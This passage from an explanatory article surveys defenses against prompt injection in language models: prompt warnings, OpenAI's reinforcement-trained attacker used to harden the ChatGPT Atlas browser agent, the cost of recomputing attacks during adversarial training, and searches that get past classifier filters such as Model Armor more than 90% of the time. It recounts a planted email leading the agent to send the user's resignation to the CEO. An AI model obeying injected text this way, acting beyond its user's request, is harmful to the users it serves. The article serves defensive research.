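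In the one comparison available, a plain warning in the prompt helped more than adversarial training did. After the model had read the untrusted text, Shi and colleagues told it not to reveal private information. This lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

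### How OpenAI trained its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning and actions. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning. In one demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

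OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version trained this way. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The company expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved.

### Collected attacks and recomputed attacks

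PGD training and CAT compute a new attack against the current weights at every update. Neither company describes doing this. Google's dataset consists mainly of attacks collected in advance. OpenAI's cycle is closer to strict adversarial training because the attacker keeps learning as the agent changes, but it alternates between finding attacks and training new versions.

The likely reason is the computation and time these attacks take. A TAP attack on Gemini took about 2,000 queries. At that rate, computing eight new attacks at each of 1,000 training updates would take about 16 million queries. Attacks on a browser agent are even slower, since OpenAI's attacker targets harmful workflows that can run for hundreds of steps.

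Collected attacks go out of date as the model learns to resist them. The clearest example is Google's result, in which old attacks succeeded 18% of the time and a new one succeeded 94.6% of the time. MixAT also became much less robust when all the attacks were computed once, before training. Collecting new attacks and retraining more often should narrow the gap, but neither company has published measurements of how quickly a newly trained model becomes vulnerable again.

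### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to block harmful inputs or outputs. Nasr and colleagues attacked four such filters, including Model Armor, which Google sells. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked legitimate messages.

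Shi and colleagues got a similar result with a filter that flags improbable text. Even when they let it wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, their best attack got through more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of a defense, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Adversarial training adds no computation once the model is in use, but a classifier has to run on every request. The 2NL estimate gives a rough idea of how much computation that adds. Most of the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' test are versions of BERT, a small model. A version with 110 million weights would add a little over 1% to the computation of a chat model with 8 billion, if both process the same text. Two of the defenses that Shi and colleagues tried instead use a second language model to check whether an attack has taken place. If that model is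 as large as the first and reads the whole exchange, it roughly doubles the computation.

Developers can also train a detector adversarially. Howe and colleagues' results, including the failure against strings at the beginning of the text, apply most directly to such detectors, because nearly all of their models were classifiers.
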